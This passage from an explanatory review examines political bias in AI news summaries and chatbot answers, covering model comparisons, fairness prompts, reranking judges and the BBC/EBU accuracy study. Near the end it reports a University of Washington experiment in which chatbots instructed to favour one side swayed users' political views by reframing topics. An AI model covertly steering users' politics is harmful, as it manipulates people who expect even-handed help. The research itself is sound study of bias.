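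| Gemma 3 (12) | 48 points | 0.54 | 49% | 10.3% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 58 points | 0.52 | 45% | 9.1% | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 (8) | 59 points | 0.41 | 44% | 8.2% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 61 points | 0.42 | 42% | 6.7% | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 55 points | 0.47 | 41% | 9.3% | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72) | 50 points | 0.59 | 53% | 8.0% | 0.30 |

The medium-sized model did better than the largest one in the same family on all five measures for Llama, four for Gemma and three for Qwen. Huang and colleagues recommend medium-sized models for this reason and because they cost less to run.

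That advice is stronger than the evidence. Many of the differences are tiny, and the largest Qwen had the most neutral wording of all 13 models. The largest Llama also stayed closer to the facts in its sources, scoring 0.455 for factual consistency, compared with 0.414 for the medium-sized one. A developer who chose the smaller Llama for its political balance might get more factual errors.

The length of the summaries also complicates the comparison. The medium-sized Llama wrote about 400 words on average, close to the researchers' limit of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so some of its summaries were probably cut off. If that happened before a summary reached one side's argument, it would look biased because of the limit.

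Earlier research found that models rely too heavily on whatever comes first in their input. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting a left, centre or right article first and comparing the results with those from a random order. They found no statistically significant difference in any of their 195 comparisons, and the average effect was 0.06 standard deviations.

This is reassuring about the size of the gap between leans, but none of the five measures shows which lean benefits. The gap could stay the same size even if each side got more space whenever its article came first.

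The tests may also have been too insensitive. With the usual threshold, about ten of 195 independent comparisons should look significant by chance alone. The tests found none, possibly because they compared averages across all the events. Comparing each event with itself in a different order would have detected smaller effects. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer can randomize the order of the articles for each story, which takes little effort and prevents the same lean from always coming first.

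### Correcting a summary with instructions

Huang and colleagues tried four prompts to make the summaries fairer. In one, they told the model to separate facts from opinions and represent different perspectives evenly. In another, they told it only that it was an unbiased assistant. A structured prompt included instructions to identify each side's viewpoint, acknowledge when an article is one-sided, add no opinions and reflect all the articles. The last prompt included each publisher's name and lean, with instructions to represent viewpoints in proportion and preserve each article's tone.

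The prompts strongly affected the share of neutral sentences and both measures of political mix, but a prompt that improved one model's summaries could make another's worse. The structured prompt gave the most consistent results, so it is the best starting point for a developer who can't test several prompts.

No prompt did much to keep the summary's treatment of prominent people close to that in the sources. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model represents its attitude to a person too deeply for an instruction to change. The measure may also be part of the problem, because its classifier can mistake criticism made by a person for criticism of that person, whatever the prompt.

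All three medium-sized models also named fewer of the people and organisations in the sources when given a fairness prompt. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the models gaining balance by narrowing what they include. A likely reason is that setting out viewpoints takes space, so a model writes "critics of the investigation" instead of naming the critics. Readers then can't tell whether the critics are independent lawyers or the president's own staff. A developer could instruct the model to name the main speakers on each side and state their interest in the outcome.

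The prompt that included the publishers' leans increased neutral wording the most, but Huang and colleagues judge it worse overall because its summaries shared far fewer words with the articles. The medium-sized Llama's score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap from 0 to 1, fell from 0.375 to 0.337 with this prompt and only to 0.368 with the structured one.

The lean labels may not have caused the drop. The prompt also changed the instructions, so the test can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the wording around them. Neutral rewriting lowers ROUGE-1 by itself, because it replaces the articles' words. The published scores are also oddly regular. For the Llama and Qwen models, this prompt lowered the score by 0.037 or 0.038 in nearly every case, whatever the model's size and the order of the articles. Separate runs of different models would normally vary more than that.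 Someone should repeat the comparison with the labels as the only difference between the prompts.

### Choosing among several summaries

A system can write several summaries and keep the best instead of improving a single one. Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family compare summaries from all the models in that family in pairs, and kept the summary that won most often. With Llama, this narrowed the gap between political leans and left the other measures about the same. With Qwen, it changed almost nothing. With Gemma, it improved the match with the sources' political mix but made most other measures worse.

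Huang and colleagues told the judge to favour both fair coverage of every viewpoint and emphasis that matched the sources, but these goals can conflict when the sources are uneven. The judge's example of a bad summary also contained easily spotted words such as "brilliant" and "stubbornly", so it may have learned to reject loaded wording more than missing arguments. A developer should give the judge a single rule for how a summary divides its space among viewpoints.

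A judge can also choose only among the summaries the models have written, so if every candidate leaves out the same argument, the chosen one will too. The developer could have the judge list what is missing and send the list back to the model that writes the summary.

In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), Ri, Deas and McKeown first checked which automatic measures of summary quality agreed with human annotators. Measures based on language models did better than traditional ones that compare words. The researchers then used the better measures to rank candidate summaries of political perspectives. This worked well, and training a model on the rankings improved its summaries further. Checking the measures first probably helped, because ranking with a poor measure would favor the wrong summaries.

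Lei and Huang (2025) instead had software map the events in the articles before the model wrote anything. The map shows which events several articles report, how events relate, and which ones an article describes in moral terms. If one outlet reports a protest and its cause while another reports only the protest, the map shows the omission. In automatic and human evaluations, the method reduced loaded wording and slanted selection of information. It therefore addresses omissions, unlike a prompt asking for a neutral tone.

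Some instructions add political slant without mentioning politics. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite 13,508 New York Times articles to make them more engaging. On average, the new versions were also more politically slanted, and the articles that became most engaging tended to gain the most slant. When they asked for less engaging versions, the slant fell.

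The researchers then trained a small Llama model on a weighted combination of two goals, raising engagement and controlling slant. The model made articles more engaging without a significant increase in slant, mainly by changing features such as provocative language and the balance of perspectives. It rewrote single articles, so the effect on summaries of several articles could differ. But a developer who asks for "punchy" summaries should check whether that word affects their balance.

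### Chatbots that answer news questions

Tests of the chatbots people use have mostly measured accuracy and sourcing. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The broadcasters collected the answers in late May and early June 2025, so the models tested are now old.

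The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common of these problems, appearing in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%. A sourcing problem could be a claim that the cited page didn't support, a source that nobody could verify or no source at all.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
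|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the significant sourcing problems, so the headline figures reflect one product's failure as much as a general weakness. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would fall from 31% to about 18%, and the overall figure from 45% to about 34%.

The broadcasters also checked for editorializing, which the EBU defines as adding words that aren't in the cited source and imply a point of view or value judgement. Missing context, the third most common problem, affected 14% of answers, so significant editorializing affected at most 14%. This suggests that chatbots misreported where a claim came from more often than they added their own opinions.

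The check for context comes closest to a test of balance, because it assessed whether an answer gave a non-expert reader enough background and relevant perspectives. However, an answer could fail for omitting a date or a whole side, and the 14% figure doesn't separate the two.

Chatbots did worse on contested questions than on simple ones. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A chatbot can answer the World Cup question with a number, but a good answer about Orbán has to define "dictator" and say who calls him one and who disagrees.

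One of the worst answers shows why a system needs to identify whether a page is news, opinion or satire before using it to represent anyone. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from one of the broadcaster's satirical segments as fact. It linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. A reliability floor for outlets wouldn't have helped, because a broadcaster can publish careful news and comedy under the same name.

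The study can't show which sources the chatbots would have chosen unprompted, because the broadcasters began each question by asking the chatbot to use their own reporting where possible. That request may also have increased sourcing errors by encouraging the chatbots to credit the broadcasters with claims found elsewhere. The judges also had an interest in the outcome, since their employers compete with chatbots for readers. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. But a broadcaster's own journalists are among the people best placed to notice when a chatbot has misreported its work.

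The chatbots had improved since an earlier round of tests by the BBC. Among answers the BBC judged, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. This comparison is a better guide to the trend than the overall figure, because the BBC did the judging both times. The share of questions the chatbots refused to answer also fell, from 3% to 0.5%.

The October 2025 report still seems to be the latest round of the research, which the EBU has said it wants to continue on a rolling basis. In July 2026, the EBU campaigned at a United Nations event for accountability from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

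A more recent test gives a better impression of today's chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and researchers from NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline. AI summaries at the top of search results may need more caution, depending on the product.

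That difference matters because many people see a search summary without having asked for one. The test used false claims, so a good answer had to reject them. A chatbot could do this well and still treat the sides unfairly in a dispute about values.

Xia and colleagues' 2026 test of AI-powered browsers came closer to measuring balance. They concluded that the browsers' summaries were broadly accurate and less politically biased than the original articles. That helps someone reading one slanted article, but it could cause a problem in a system that picks articles to represent each side, because moderating the articles may also weaken the arguments they were chosen for.

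### Giving opinions is a different task

Tests of how chatbots answer political questions often receive more attention than tests of summaries, but they don't measure how chatbots summarize news. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes one such analysis, which the Washington Post published in June 2026. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides' arguments in 93%.

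These models were recent when the Post tested them, unlike those in FairNews. But a chatbot answering a political question chooses which arguments to give, while a model summarising six articles has to report the arguments in them. GPT-5.5 might do that evenly despite its one-sided answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might still leave out a side's best point.

The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study from February and March 2026, in which political scientists and computer scientists asked models to take positions on statements from questionnaires for Danish election candidates. They gave the models no background information, so the answers depended entirely on training. The researchers concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. A model's own views have less influence when it summarizes well-chosen sources, though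 they can still affect which sentences it keeps.

To measure how models' answers relate to their summaries, a researcher could ask several models the Post's questions, then have them summarise evenly divided articles on the same subjects. If the models with the most one-sided answers also wrote the most one-sided summaries, developers could use the quicker opinion test as a warning. Otherwise they could learn little about a news product from a good score on the Post's test.

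### Whether a slanted summary changes readers' views

One-sided AI summaries can change what people think. In the 2025 experiment with a mock search page, they did so even though participants didn't argue about politics with the AI or need to click on anything.

Conversation can have a similar effect. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) describes a University of Washington experiment in which Democrats and Republicans discussed political questions with versions of ChatGPT. Some used an ordinary version, while others used one that the researchers had told to favour liberal or conservative views. Members of both parties moved towards the views that their biased version favoured. The biased versions often tried to persuade people by reframing the topic.

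A chatbot probably persuades people more than a summary they read once, because it can answer their objections. But a summary's framing could influence readers in much the same way. A summary of the Florida announcement that discusses only disease leads readers to judge the policy by its effect on health, and one that discusses only parents' rights leads them to judge it by who should decide, even if neither contains a false or loaded sentence.

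Both experiments used deliberate slant, which is stronger than the accidental slant found in most of the tests above. An average lean of three points on the Polarization Index may not noticeably affect someone who reads one summary. A small effect could still matter if millions of people read summaries with the same lean every day, but measuring it would take a much larger experiment that followed readers for months.

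Readers' trust in AI makes slant harder for them to notice. The EBU's report cites BBC research in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. In the same research, 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. An outlet that a system picks to represent one side can therefore lose readers' trust because of the system's errors.
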